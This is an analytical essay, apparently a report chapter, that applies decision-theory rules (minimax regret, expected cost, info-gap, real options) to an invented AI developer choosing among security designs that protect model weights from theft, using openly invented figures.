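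Nobody has data on such events, so the expected loss depends mainly on where the list ends. The invented developer's list ends at $50 billion. If it ended at $500 billion, the top of C's benefit range would rise from $9 billion to $90 billion, even assuming that C works less well against stronger attackers.

Break-even analysis doesn't solve this problem either. For a loss of $1 trillion, C needs to cut the probability by only 0.03 points and D by 0.165. No expert can tell a cut of 0.03 points from one of 0.003, so almost any expensive measure would seem to pass, including one that barely works. The developer can limit the sum to losses it can describe, record the stopping point in the register, and show the result for several others. For losses beyond that point, it can rely on a hard requirement such as the 180-day rule and let the board decide whether it is worth its shadow price.

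## Choosing among the designs that remain

The 180-day rule excludes current practice (A) and hardened access (B), so the invented developer must choose between the weight enclave (C) and the isolated facility (D). D removes more risk than C but costs $1.35 billion more, and nobody knows how likely a theft is. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, and the rules do not all lead to the same design.

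To compare the remaining designs, the developer fixes the loss from a theft at $10 billion and replaces its range of probabilities with three scenarios. It also assumes that every design works less well against stronger attackers. All the figures are invented.

| Scenario | Baseline probability of theft | B removes | C removes | D removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threat | 2% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
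| Medium threat | 20% | 15% | 50% | 85% |
| High threat | 60% | 5% | 30% | 75% |

The total cost of a design is its incremental cost plus the expected loss that remains. For C under a medium threat, that is:

$300 million + 0.20 × 0.50 × $10 billion = $1,300 million

| Total cost, $ million | Low threat | Medium threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: current practice | 200 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
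| B: hardened access | 200 | 1,760 | 5,760 |
| C: weight enclave | 380 | 1,300 | 4,500 |
| D: isolated facility | 1,670 | 1,950 | 3,150 |

A and B stay in the table so that the board can see what it costs to exclude them.

### Dominance

One design dominates another if it costs no more in any scenario and less in at least one. People who disagree completely about how likely each scenario is can still agree that one design dominates another, because they only have to compare costs within each scenario.

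B dominates A. The two tie under a low threat, where B costs $60 million and saves $60 million in expected losses, and B is cheaper overall in the other two scenarios. But B would no longer dominate A if it cost $80 million, the top of its range. Neither C nor D dominates the other, because C is cheaper under a low or medium threat and D is cheaper under a high one.

### Expected cost

To calculate an expected cost, the developer needs a weight for each scenario, meaning the probability that this scenario is the real one. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected cost of C is:

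0.5 × 380 + 0.3 × 1,300 + 0.2 × 4,500 = $1,480 million

The same sum gives $1,900 million for A, $1,780 million for B and $2,050 million for D, so C wins by a wide margin.

Nobody has good evidence for these weights, but the developer can calculate how wrong they would have to be to change the result. Suppose the weights on low and medium threat stay in the ratio 5 to 3. D then costs $1,050 million more than C on average across those two scenarios, and $1,350 million less under a high threat. D therefore wins only if the weight on a high threat exceeds:

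1,050 ÷ (1,050 + 1,350) ≈ 44%

An adviser who puts that weight at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 40 per cent can both support C. Advisers need to settle a disagreement about the weight only if their estimates lie on opposite sides of 44 per cent.

Advisers who refuse to give probabilities may still agree on which scenarios are more likely. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, suggest using this agreement, for example by requiring that an extreme scenario be less likely than a core one. Suppose the advisers agree only that a medium threat is no likelier than a low one, and a high threat no likelier than a medium one. C then has a lower expected cost than D whatever the exact probabilities, because D costs $1,350 million less than C in the high-threat scenario but a total of $1,940 million more across the other two, each of which is at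 least as likely.

The result is more sensitive to the dollar estimates than to the weights. With the original weights, D becomes cheaper than C if a theft would cost more than about $17.3 billion. If D's cost were at the bottom of its range and C's at the top, their expected costs would be almost equal, at $1,600 million for D and $1,580 million for C.

### Worst-case choice

A developer that distrusts all weights can choose the design whose highest total cost is lowest. It would choose D, which costs at most $3,150 million, while C could cost $4,500 million. This rule requires the list of scenarios and the costs, but no probabilities.

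The choice then depends heavily on the list, because only the high-threat column affects it. If the highest baseline probability on the list were below 30 per cent instead of 60, with the same risk reductions, C would win. Someone who wants D therefore has a reason to add a more frightening scenario.

A severe enough scenario has the opposite effect. Some of the experts RAND interviewed believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Suppose the developer reflects this view by adding a scenario in which theft is certain under every design. The total cost is then $10,300 million with C and $11,650 million with D, so worst-case choice now leads to C. If all four designs were still options, it would lead to A, which involves no spending, because the other designs would not prevent the theft either. Anderson and Zachary object to the rule because a single disaster scenario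 can determine which design is chosen, even though the choice makes little difference in that scenario.

### Minimax regret

Regret is how much more the chosen design costs than the best design for the world that turns out to be real. Under the minimax regret rule, which goes back to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage, the developer picks the design whose largest possible regret is smallest. A scenario in which every design does equally badly therefore doesn't affect the choice. Anderson and Zachary compared minimax regret with worst-case choice on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, with costs drawn between 0 and 1. Minimax regret had a slightly lower average cost, 0.329 compared with 0.343.

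The developer again needs no weights, but it does need a complete list of options, because regret compares each design with the best one available. This turns out to decide the result:

| Regret, $ million | Low threat | Medium threat | High threat | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, compared only with D | 0 | 0 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| D, compared only with C | 1,290 | 650 | 0 | 1,290 |
| C, with A and B restored | 180 | 0 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
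| D, with A and B restored | 1,470 | 650 | 0 | 1,470 |

D wins when only C and D are on the list. Adding A and B back makes C win, even though A and B do badly, with largest regrets of $2,850 million and $2,610 million. A and B cost little when the threat is low, so including them raises D's regret in that case. D loses when all four designs are on the list, even though it beats each of the other three in a pairwise comparison.

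Such a rule violates what decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding or removing an option nobody would choose should not change the choice among the rest. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a similar case, in which a player is indifferent between three actions but prefers one of the remaining two when the third is removed. No fixed ranking of the actions can describe that behaviour. Worst-case choice avoids this problem because a design's highest cost doesn't depend on which other designs are on the list.

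Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker principle, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes among its axioms for the rule. Adding an option that isn't strictly the best in any scenario can't change the choice among the existing ones. Dominated options therefore don't affect that choice, as *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out. If B is already on the developer's list, adding A makes no difference, but if neither is on the list, adding either one switches the choice from D to C.

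This makes the rule easy to manipulate. Suppose a supplier that wants to sell C proposes another design for $50 million, with a capped link that passes the 180-day test but an unlocked side door that leaves the risk of theft as high as before. Its total cost under a low threat is $250 million. That raises D's largest regret to $1,420 million, so C wins, and the supplier never has to build the design it added. A supplier of D could respond by proposing a fifth design that costs $2.8 billion and removes 98 per cent of the risk in every scenario. Adding it to the original four would raise C's largest regret to $1,580 million, so D would win again.

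Anderson and Zachary prove that this kind of manipulation is widely possible. If an option is strictly the best in at least one scenario, it can always be made the minimax regret choice by adding another option to the list. They suggest measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one, since an extreme new option moves the median less. This doesn't help the developer, because with so few designs, median regret still leads to D from the list of two and C from the list of four.

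The same problem can arise when different departments each choose their own measures. In an example from Anderson and Zachary, a project costs 3 in one scenario and nothing in another, while doing without it costs nothing in the first and 4 in the second. Considered alone, the project goes ahead because its worst case is 3 rather than 4. With two identical projects whose costs add up, it is best to do only one, because doing both could cost 6 and doing one costs at most 4. If a developer's facilities team chooses the locks and its personnel team chooses the vetting, the developer could therefore buy more than the same rule would recommend for the whole company.

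### Extreme scenarios in British electricity planning

Britain's electricity system operator used minimax regret in 2015 to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. It valued each megawatt-hour of unmet demand at £17,000 and each megawatt of new capacity at £49,000, and considered five core scenarios and 14 variations, such as a severe winter.

Anderson and Zachary found that two of the 19 scenarios, the most extreme at either end, determined the recommended 47.8 gigawatts. The planners could have changed the other 17 without affecting the recommendation, as long as none became more extreme than those two. In 2021 a government-appointed panel of experts was still concerned that the scenarios that determined the result might be too extreme.

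The invented developer has the same problem. If it lowers the high-threat probability from 60 to 58 per cent, C's largest regret falls to $1,260 million and C beats D even with A and B excluded. No adviser can distinguish 58 per cent from 60. The $60 million gap between C and D in the two-design comparison is also small compared with the $900 million range of D's cost. The developer should treat the result as close to a tie rather than as a recommendation for D.

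### Which designs belong on the list

Screening can therefore change which design is chosen, so the developer has to disclose which designs it compared. If the 180-day rule is binding, there is a case for leaving out A and B, because the developer could not have chosen them and it makes little sense to regret passing up an unavailable design. But the board can waive the rule, and a director who later asks why the company spent so much will probably compare the bill with the cost of current practice.

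A developer should list two designs if it would never grant a waiver and four if it might. Either way, it should close the list before anyone calculates regret, so that a supplier can't add a convenient design afterwards. It should also publish the results from both lists, so that outsiders can see that the ranking depends on A and B.

The table also gives the shadow price of the 180-day rule. In spending alone, the rule costs $300 million, because C is the cheapest design that passes and staying with A costs nothing extra. Counting theft as well, the rule costs less:

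- Under a low threat, C costs $380 million and the cheapest excluded design costs $200 million, so the shadow price is $180 million.
- Under a medium or high threat, the cheapest design passes anyway, and the shadow price is zero.
- In expected cost, C is the cheapest of all four designs, so the shadow price is again zero.

If the probabilities of medium and high threat stay in a ratio of 3 to 2, the rule raises the expected cost only when the developer thinks the probability of a low threat is above about 81 per cent. A board that is less sure than this that few capable attackers want its model weights can keep the rule without raising its expected cost.

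### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for problems with too many unknowns to reduce to a few scenarios. Analysts simulate a candidate plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and identify the conditions under which it tends to fail. They then change the plan to cope with those conditions and repeat the process. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that planners use the method widely for climate and disaster risk, and that they can use it to judge a plan by several measures of success at once.

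For the invented developer, a simple version varies the loss from a theft as well as the threat:

| Scenario | Loss above which C beats both A and B | Loss above which D beats C |
|---|---|---|
| Low threat | $40 billion | $225 billion |
| Medium threat | $3.4 billion | $19.3 billion |
| High threat | $1.7 billion | $5 billion |

The developer's range for the loss from a theft ends at $50 billion, so C is never worse than D under a low threat. C is worse than D under a medium threat if a theft would cost more than $19.3 billion, and under a high threat if it would cost more than $5 billion. The engineers can then try to improve C for those conditions, for instance with stricter rules about drives, and run the test again.

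The developer needs a definition of failure and a model that it can run many times. It can start without probabilities, but it will soon need them. If C fails in 30 per cent of the simulated futures, that figure depends on how the analysts sampled the futures, just as the result of a Monte Carlo simulation does. Someone still has to judge whether a high threat combined with a large loss is plausible enough to justify spending another $1.35 billion.

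### Info-gap theory and Sniedovich's criticism

Info-gap theory, introduced by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, measures how wrong a best estimate can be before a design stops being acceptable. The developer has to supply the estimate, a description of how errors could grow, and a limit on the total cost it can accept. The developer then picks the design that tolerates the largest error.

Suppose the best estimate is the medium threat, and only the baseline probability is uncertain. If the developer can accept a total cost of $2 billion, C is acceptable up to a baseline probability of 34 per cent and D only up to 23 per cent. With a limit of $2.5 billion, C is acceptable up to 44 per cent and D up to 57 per cent. The choice switches from C to D when the limit passes about $2.2 billion, so it depends on the total cost the board decides to accept.

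The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has argued that info-gap analysis is unsuitable for severe uncertainty, the very condition its supporters recommend it for. If the best estimate is little more than a guess, the truth may be far from it, yet the analysis works outwards from the estimate only until the design fails, so it doesn't show how the design performs beyond that point. Sniedovich also considers info-gap robustness a form of worst-case analysis around the estimate rather than a new theory. Supporters answer that the method sets no upper limit on the error, so it doesn't assume that the truth is close to the estimate.

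The developer's figures bear out part of the criticism. With one uncertain quantity, the starting estimate doesn't affect the ranking, because each design simply has a highest tolerable probability. With two it can. Suppose the probability could be higher than estimated and both designs could remove less risk than estimated, by the same percentage in each case, and the cost limit is $2.5 billion:

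| Best estimate of the baseline probability | Error that C tolerates | Error that D tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | 23% |
| 40% | 5% | 6% |

An estimate of 20 per cent favours C, and one of 40 per cent narrowly favours D. A developer whose advisers give estimates from 2 to 60 per cent has no strong reason to start from either figure. Info-gap analysis is more useful when the starting estimate is fairly good, as it is for the price of shielding.

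### What the developer must supply

All the rules require estimates of cost and loss. They differ in what else the developer has to provide:

| Rule | Additional information | Choice between C and D | Choice among all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | None | No winner | Excludes only A |
| Expected cost | A weight for each scenario | C | C |
| Worst-case choice | A defensible most extreme scenario | D | D |
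| Minimax regret | Defensible extreme scenarios and a fixed list of options | D, narrowly | C |
| Robust decision making | Many futures and a definition of failure | Depends on the threat and the loss | Depends on the threat and the loss |
| Info-gap | A best estimate, a pattern of errors and a cost limit | C below a limit of about $2.2 billion, D above it | The same, if C meets the limit at the best estimate |

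The developer should choose its rule before it sees this table. Otherwise an executive can pick whichever rule selects the design they already want, worst-case choice for D or expected cost for C, and still appear to have followed a method.

The expected-cost rule has the best theoretical support. In 1954 Savage showed that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions must act as if they assigned probabilities and maximised expected utility. Anderson and Zachary prove that any continuous rule that scores designs by their regrets and satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives is the expected-cost rule with some set of weights. A developer that avoids stating its weights can therefore end up with an inconsistent rule, or with weights it has never examined.

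### A test of robust methods in cybersecurity

Zhang and Malacaria (2025), in *Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support*, tested some of these ideas on simulated computer networks. They represented each network as an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder could take from the outside to a target, with a probability of success for each step. The risk is the chance of success along the intruder's best path. The defender has a limited budget for security controls and knows the effectiveness of each one only as a range.

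They compared several ways of choosing controls, including minimax regret and their own method, min-product, which multiplies a plan's risks across all scenarios and picks the plan with the smallest product. The benchmark was the plan chosen by assuming that the midpoint of every range is the true value. They tested 20 random networks at each of four sizes, choosing the plans on 500 scenarios and scoring them on 1,000 new ones. When a control's effectiveness could be up to 50 per cent above or below its midpoint, minimax regret lowered average risk by 5.7 to 9.9 per cent compared with the benchmark, and min-product by 5.8 to 11.6 per cent.

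These gains are small compared with the added risk from ignoring the network's layout. In one group of networks, a defender who bought the most effective controls without considering where they went had an average risk of 0.418, against 0.071 for the midpoint plan. This supports checking every route out of an enclave before paying for an even slower link.

The comparison between the two robust methods is weaker. Zhang and Malacaria scored the plans by average risk, although minimax regret is meant to limit how far a plan can fall short of the best one. A product is also less sensitive to high risks than an average is, contrary to what they write. Risks of 10 and 90 per cent have the same average as two risks of 50 per cent but a smaller product (0.09 against 0.25), so min-product selects the plan that could leave a 90 per cent risk. If the invented developer multiplied its total costs across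 the three scenarios, which goes beyond what Zhang and Malacaria did, it would choose B from the four designs. B's low cost under a low threat would outweigh the extra $1.26 billion it would cost compared with C under a high threat.

Zhang and Malacaria define regret as a ratio instead of a difference, which also changes the developer's choice from the list of two. Under a low threat, D costs 4.4 times as much as C, while under a high threat, C costs only 1.4 times as much as D. Minimizing the largest ratio therefore leads to C, while minimizing the largest difference leads to D. An overspend from $1 million to $4 million has the same ratio as one from $1 billion to $4 billion, so a developer that has to pay the bill in dollars should prefer the difference.

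They also refuse to use regret to choose between separate products, in their case three bundles of smart-home devices, because they argue that the ratio is meaningless when its two parts come from mutually exclusive options. Their argument would rule out regret for C and D too. But regret always compares the option someone chose with one they gave up, and the comparison makes sense as long as both figures measure the same thing. A better reason for caution is that regret depends on which options are listed.

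### Whether cost-benefit analysis suits the problem

Ziosi and colleagues reject part of this approach. They write that cost-benefit analysis is "poorly suited to safety-critical, high-uncertainty environments" and struggles with public goods and with harms that nobody can quantify. They attribute this to *Risk management* (2019), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The standard lists cost-benefit analysis among its techniques for selecting between options, alongside decision trees, game theory and multi-criteria analysis. This suggests that the commission sees a use for the technique, but it doesn't refute Ziosi and colleagues, because a standard can include a technique and still warn about its limits.

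Their claim is partly right. If the developer had put one probability and one loss into a formula and reported the net benefit, the board would not have learned that D is preferable when the weight on a high threat exceeds 44 per cent or the loss exceeds $17.3 billion. If its advisers' estimates fall on both sides of those figures, an expected cost can't settle their disagreement.

The claim is too broad if it covers calculations that report these switching points. In the example, the advisers can differ by 40 percentage points in the weight they give a high threat and still choose the same design. Worst-case choice, minimax regret and robust decision making also depend on guesses about theft and loss, because they start from the same total costs. They don't use the weights, at least at first, but they still leave out any harm that is missing from the table. Safety-critical industries in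 Britain already weigh cost against risk once the risk is below the regulator's limit.

Ziosi and colleagues describe all these techniques, including robust decision making, as largely untested for their suitability to frontier AI, and they list the choice of method as an open problem.

Their point about public goods concerns the gap between the developer's loss and society's. With the original weights, design A has the lowest expected cost if the loss is $2 billion, C if it is $10 billion and D if it is $20 billion. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore show where a developer and a government would disagree, as long as it includes the public's loss.

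An analyst can also build caution into the calculation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy, sees strong arguments for counting society's aversion to uncertainty when appraising public projects. Other things being equal, this favours projects with more predictable results. D is more predictable than C, because its total costs range from $1,670 million to $3,150 million, while C's range from $380 million to $4,500 million.

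A standard way to include this aversion is to choose the design with the lowest value of:

Σ weight × e^(k × total cost)

The number k measures how strongly the board dislikes large losses. When k is close to zero, the formula gives the same choice as expected cost. As k grows, the most expensive scenario counts for more, until the formula gives the same choice as the worst-case rule. With the original weights and costs in billions of dollars, the choice changes from C to D when k exceeds about 0.43.

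A board can judge whether it is risk-averse enough to choose D by considering a simpler gamble, an even chance of losing $1 billion or nothing. The average loss is $500 million, and a board with a k of 0.43 would pay about $553 million to avoid the gamble. A board that would pay more should choose D, even though C has the lower expected cost. Many boards might pay that much, so C's $570 million advantage in expected cost may not be enough reason to choose it.

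Harms that nobody can price remain outside every version of the formula, so the board still needs hard requirements for those.

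## Paying for better information and keeping options open

If the invented developer puts weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on a low, medium and high threat, its cheapest design is the weight enclave (C), at an expected $1,480 million. Under a high threat, however, the isolated facility (D) would cost $1,350 million less than C. The developer could pay someone to find out which threat it faces before it signs a contract. The most it should pay is the value of information, which is the expected saving from learning something before choosing.

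### The value of a perfect answer

Suppose someone could tell the developer the true scenario with certainty. It would build C under a low or medium threat and D under a high one. Before hearing the answer, it would expect to pay:

0.5 × 380 + 0.3 × 1,300 + 0.2 × 3,150 = $1,210 million

That is $270 million less than $1,480 million. The whole saving comes from a 20 per cent chance of avoiding a $1,350 million mistake, because the developer would have built C anyway under a low or medium threat. No study of the threat can be worth more than $270 million to this developer, so it can turn down any proposal that costs more.

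This ceiling assumes that the 180-day rule holds. If the board would waive it, a developer that learned the threat was low could stay with current practice (A) and save another $180 million in that scenario. The ceiling would then be $360 million.

### A study that makes mistakes

Real analysts are less reliable. Suppose a team studies the threat and raises a flag if it believes the threat is high. It raises the flag 80 per cent of the time when the threat is high, and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. These rates are also invented.

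High threat and a flag: 0.20 × 0.80 = 16%

Lower threat and a flag: 0.80 × 0.10 = 8%

The team raises a flag in 24 per cent of cases and is right in two-thirds of them, so a flag raises the probability of a high threat from 20 to 67 per cent. This is above the 44 per cent at which D becomes cheaper than C, so the developer switches to D. Without a flag, the probability falls to about 5 per cent, so the developer stays with C.

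A correct flag saves $1,350 million. A false one costs $1,050 million on average, because the developer buys isolation it didn't need. The study is therefore worth:

0.16 × 1,350 − 0.08 × 1,050 = $132 million

The developer still has to subtract the study's price from its value. False alarms greatly reduce that value. Halving them, from 10 to 5 per cent, would add $42 million, while halving the missed threats, from 20 to 10 per cent, would add only $27 million. A study by a team that caught every high threat but also raised false alarms in a third of the other cases would be worth nothing, because the developer would do better to ignore it.

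The result also depends on what the developer believed beforehand. The next table keeps low and medium threat in the ratio 5 to 3:

| Weight on a high threat before the study | Choice without the study | Value of a perfect answer | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | C | $68 million | $0 |
| 10% | C | $135 million | $14 million |
| 20% | C | $270 million | $132 million |
| 44% | C and D about equal | about $590 million | about $410 million |
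| 60% | D | $420 million | $216 million |
| 80% | D | $210 million | $0 |

Information is worth most to a board that is nearly undecided between its options. A board that is already fairly sure would need a much more accurate study to change its mind. The $132 million estimate is no more reliable than the 20 per cent weight used to calculate it. Still, an adviser who puts that weight at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 60 per cent could agree to buy a $5 million study.

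The study takes time as well as money. C removes $720 million of the expected loss over three years. If the risk is spread evenly over that period, each month the developer keeps A instead of C adds $20 million to its expected loss. A study that delayed C by seven months would add $140 million, which is more than the study is worth.

### Waiting to see

The developer could also buy nothing and wait for events to show how serious the threat is. Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn made an economic case for this in 2003, using the theory of real options. A real option is the opportunity, without the obligation, to make, defer or abandon an investment. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues restate the hypothetical example from 2003 in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015). A consultancy charges a company $1 million for a year's work or any part of it.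 The work is equally likely to save $40,000 or $200,000 a month, and the company will know which after one month.

Hire now: 12 × $120,000 − $1 million = $440,000

Wait a month: 0.5 × (11 × $200,000 − $1 million) = $600,000

Waiting is worth an extra $160,000 because the company can decline to hire if the savings turn out to be small. Gordon and colleagues then suppose the company joins a group of firms that share details of their breaches. If forecasts of the savings based on the group's information are correct 85 per cent of the time, the company should hire at once when the forecast is good and wait a month when it is bad. It then expects $646,000, which is $46,000 more than from always waiting. If the forecasts are less than about 72 per cent accurate, always waiting is better.

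Waiting becomes more valuable as uncertainty grows and as spent money becomes harder to recover. Both considerations apply to design D, since nobody knows its benefit and a shielded hall has little resale value. Gordon (2007) told a congressional subcommittee in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector* that waiting is one way to handle benefits that are hard to estimate.

The argument holds only if the company can survive the first loss and learn from it. In the example, a month's delay costs at most $200,000 and reveals the truth. Target was in a similar position when it discovered a major breach in December 2013, and it then accelerated a planned $100 million investment in chip cards. Gordon and colleagues studied four large companies that had suffered breaches, including Target, and found that the damage to yearly earnings was often significant but the long-term financial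 effect usually was not.

The owner of stolen model weights can't get them back, and sabotage may be just as final. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) suggests that a developer may have "permanently lost" if a rival sabotages its work just as AI begins to automate AI research. This is speculation about an unprecedented situation, but a developer that takes it seriously can't assume it will be able to recover from the first incident and learn from it.

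The invented developer would also learn very little by waiting. Suppose it keeps design A for a year and would notice any theft. If the risk is spread evenly over three years, a year without a theft lowers the probability of a high threat only from 20 to about 17 per cent. A theft would raise it to about 63 per cent, slightly less than a flag from the analysts would, but the developer would have lost $10 billion. The expected loss from theft over that year is $240 million higher with design A than with design C.

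### What different sources could reveal

Since waiting is such a poor source, the developer has to look for information elsewhere. Four kinds are on offer, and each helps with different inputs:

| Source | What it could help to estimate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercises | Time needed to detect an intruder; routes around the enclave | How often real attackers try |
| Pilot facilities | Building costs; effect on research | Whether a state could break in |
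| Incident sharing | Number and type of attempts that somebody noticed | Thefts that nobody noticed |
| Threat intelligence | Who wants the weights, and how badly | Whether they would succeed against C or D |

Nevo wants the US government to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter in "live-fire" exercises led by the National Security Agency (NSA), US Cyber Command and the CIA. The teams would use unpublished software flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' login details, which commercial testers can't fully imitate. Quarterly exercises would give only 12 results in three years. A single successful attack would be enough to reveal a weakness, but if all 12 failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 22 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence.

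For the invented developer, that discovery would rarely change the choice between C and D. Suppose an exercise showed that C removes no risk under a high threat. C's expected cost would rise to $1,840 million, still less than D's $2,050 million. D would be cheaper only if C also removed less than 15 per cent of the risk under a medium threat. Hardened access (B), at $1,780 million, would become cheaper than C, so the finding could reopen the question of a waiver. But the main benefit of the exercise is that engineers can close the hole, and the developer should budget for the exercise as maintenance of whichever design it builds.

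A pilot could matter more. Nevo proposes a feasibility study, then small government sites that run finished models, and only then full-scale construction. The small sites could also provide emergency protection for models that turn out to be critical after training, and could help settle some engineering questions. For example, the Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring techniques from ordinary office systems may be infeasible at the data rates of AI computing, and a working site would show whether they are.

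However, a site that only runs finished models can't show how much isolation slows research, which is what the invented developer most needs to know. If D slowed the site's work by 5 per cent, as the developer earlier guessed, the lost work would add about $1.3 billion to D's cost. D would then be cheaper than C only if the probability of a high threat exceeded 97 per cent. The threat study would be worthless, because the developer would stay with C even if the study flagged a high threat. The same is true for any slowdown above about 2.2 per cent. The developer should therefore run a trial with one research team working under isolation before it pays analysts to study the threat.

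Shared incident records would include failed attempts, which are probably far more common than thefts. Gordon and colleagues expect sharing to be most accurate among similar firms. Frontier developers are similar, but they are also rivals, and each would like to learn from the others while revealing little about itself. The group in the hypothetical example avoids this by admitting only firms that share. Executives the researchers interviewed also wanted some protection from liability for what they disclosed.

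Threat intelligence comes closest to informing the scenario weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based companies of large-scale distillation from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means collecting a model's answers and training a different model on them. The warning identifies the companies and their method, but it gives no probability that anyone will steal model weights. It is also unclear whether the developer should raise or lower its estimate of that probability. The campaigns show strong demand for American models, but a company that can learn enough from a model's answers has less reason to steal its weights.

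Governments may know more than they publish. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, argued that AI companies would benefit from classified threat assessments. Sources told the Financial Times that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, though Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Such security assessments describe a developer's defences, which helps to estimate whether an attack would succeed, but the developer still needs to know how many attackers to expect.

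No source can tell the developer whose loss to count, so the board or a government still has to decide that.

### Starting with C and keeping D within reach

The developer doesn't have to finish its research before it builds anything. It can build C now and switch to D if it learns that the threat is high. If it can reuse nothing from C, the $300 million it spent is lost, and being able to switch is worth:

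0.2 × (4,500 − 3,150 − 300) = $210 million

If it can reuse everything, the same sum without the $300 million gives $270 million, as much as a perfect answer before building.

Both figures assume that the developer learns the truth at the start and that D is ready at once. In practice, the weights stay in C until the switch to D is complete. Under a high threat, C leaves a 42 per cent chance of theft over three years and D leaves 15 per cent. The difference is worth $75 million a month, or $15 million after weighting by the 20 per cent chance that the threat is high.

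| Months until D is working | Value of the option if nothing of C is reusable | Value if all of C is reusable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $210 million | $270 million |
| 3 | $165 million | $225 million |
| 6 | $120 million | $180 million |
| 12 | $30 million | $90 million |
| 18 | $0 | $0 |

The calculations include the full cost of D no matter how late it opens, and they cover only three years. A facility that stayed in use longer would be worth more.

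The SL5 Task Force has built its plan around this delay. Thiergart and colleagues want frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of choosing to. The Institute for Security and Technology gives the target as three to six months. Even six months is too short to put up a shielded building or design a chip, so developers have to start on both early, and they need to talk to chip makers while a chip is still in planning.

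For the invented developer, the table shows the most that such preparation could be worth. If D would take 18 months without preparation, the option has no value within the planning period. Work that cuts the delay to six months, such as finishing the drawings, reserving a site and vetting staff, is worth up to $120 million, or up to $180 million if the developer can reuse all of C.

Poor information lowers these figures. Suppose the developer must rely on the analysts' flag, without knowing whether it is correct, and needs six months to switch. The option is worth about $56 million if the developer can reuse all of C. If it can reuse nothing, it should stay with C even after a flag, because the cost of false alarms outweighs the gain from switching. A developer that expects only imperfect warnings should therefore build C from parts that D would also need, such as shielded rooms and staging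 areas for incoming data.

Nevo argues that developing the tools for SL5 doesn't slow down AI progress, since nobody has to use them yet. That is true of drawings and chip features, but a developer that has the option may still refuse to use it, because D would slow its research just when competition is fiercest. In May 2025, Thiergart assessed that the industry was not on track to have the option.

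### When to review the choice

The six months also run from the decision to switch, not from the moment the threat rises. If the board argues for four months first, D arrives after ten, and the option is worth $60 million to $120 million. The board can shorten the argument by agreeing in advance which events will reopen the choice:

| Trigger | What it changes | Where the choice changes |
|---|---|---|
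| A confirmed theft from another developer | Weight on a high threat | D above 44% |
| A model that reaches a capability threshold | Loss from a theft | D above $17.3 billion |
| A failed test of the enclave | Whether C still meets the 180-day rule | Work in the enclave stops, unless the board grants a waiver |
| A new quote for D | Incremental cost of D | D below $1.08 billion |
| A measured slowdown under C | Incremental cost of C | B cheaper than C above 1.2%, so the board reconsiders the rule |

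A trigger should start a review but not determine its outcome. Suppose ten developers face the same threat independently, and at least one has its weights stolen within a year. This would be very likely if the threat were high, but it would have about a 50 per cent chance of happening even if the threat were medium. Learning of a theft would raise the probability of a high threat from 20 to about 50 per cent, just above the switching point of 44 per cent. Details of who did it and how could easily bring the estimate back below that point.

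If the stolen weights are the developer's own, better protection for that model now serves little purpose. The review should then focus on the next model and on whether the thief still has access.

A theft that nobody notices won't set off any trigger, so the board also needs fixed dates for review. Gordon recommends following every security investment with a post-audit, which checks how well the decision worked. *Investments in Information Security* (Herath and Herath, 2008) builds such audits into a real-options model and uses Bayesian statistics to revise the estimates as results come in. The audit should compare the register's figures for cost, slowdown and detection time with what the developer has since measured, because counting thefts alone would teach the developer almost nothing.

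Capability thresholds are the easiest trigger to anticipate, because the developer plans its own training runs. If a switch to D takes six months, the developer should hold the review six months, plus the board's usual decision time, before it expects a model to cross the threshold. If the developer waited for the test result, the new model would stay in C throughout the switch.
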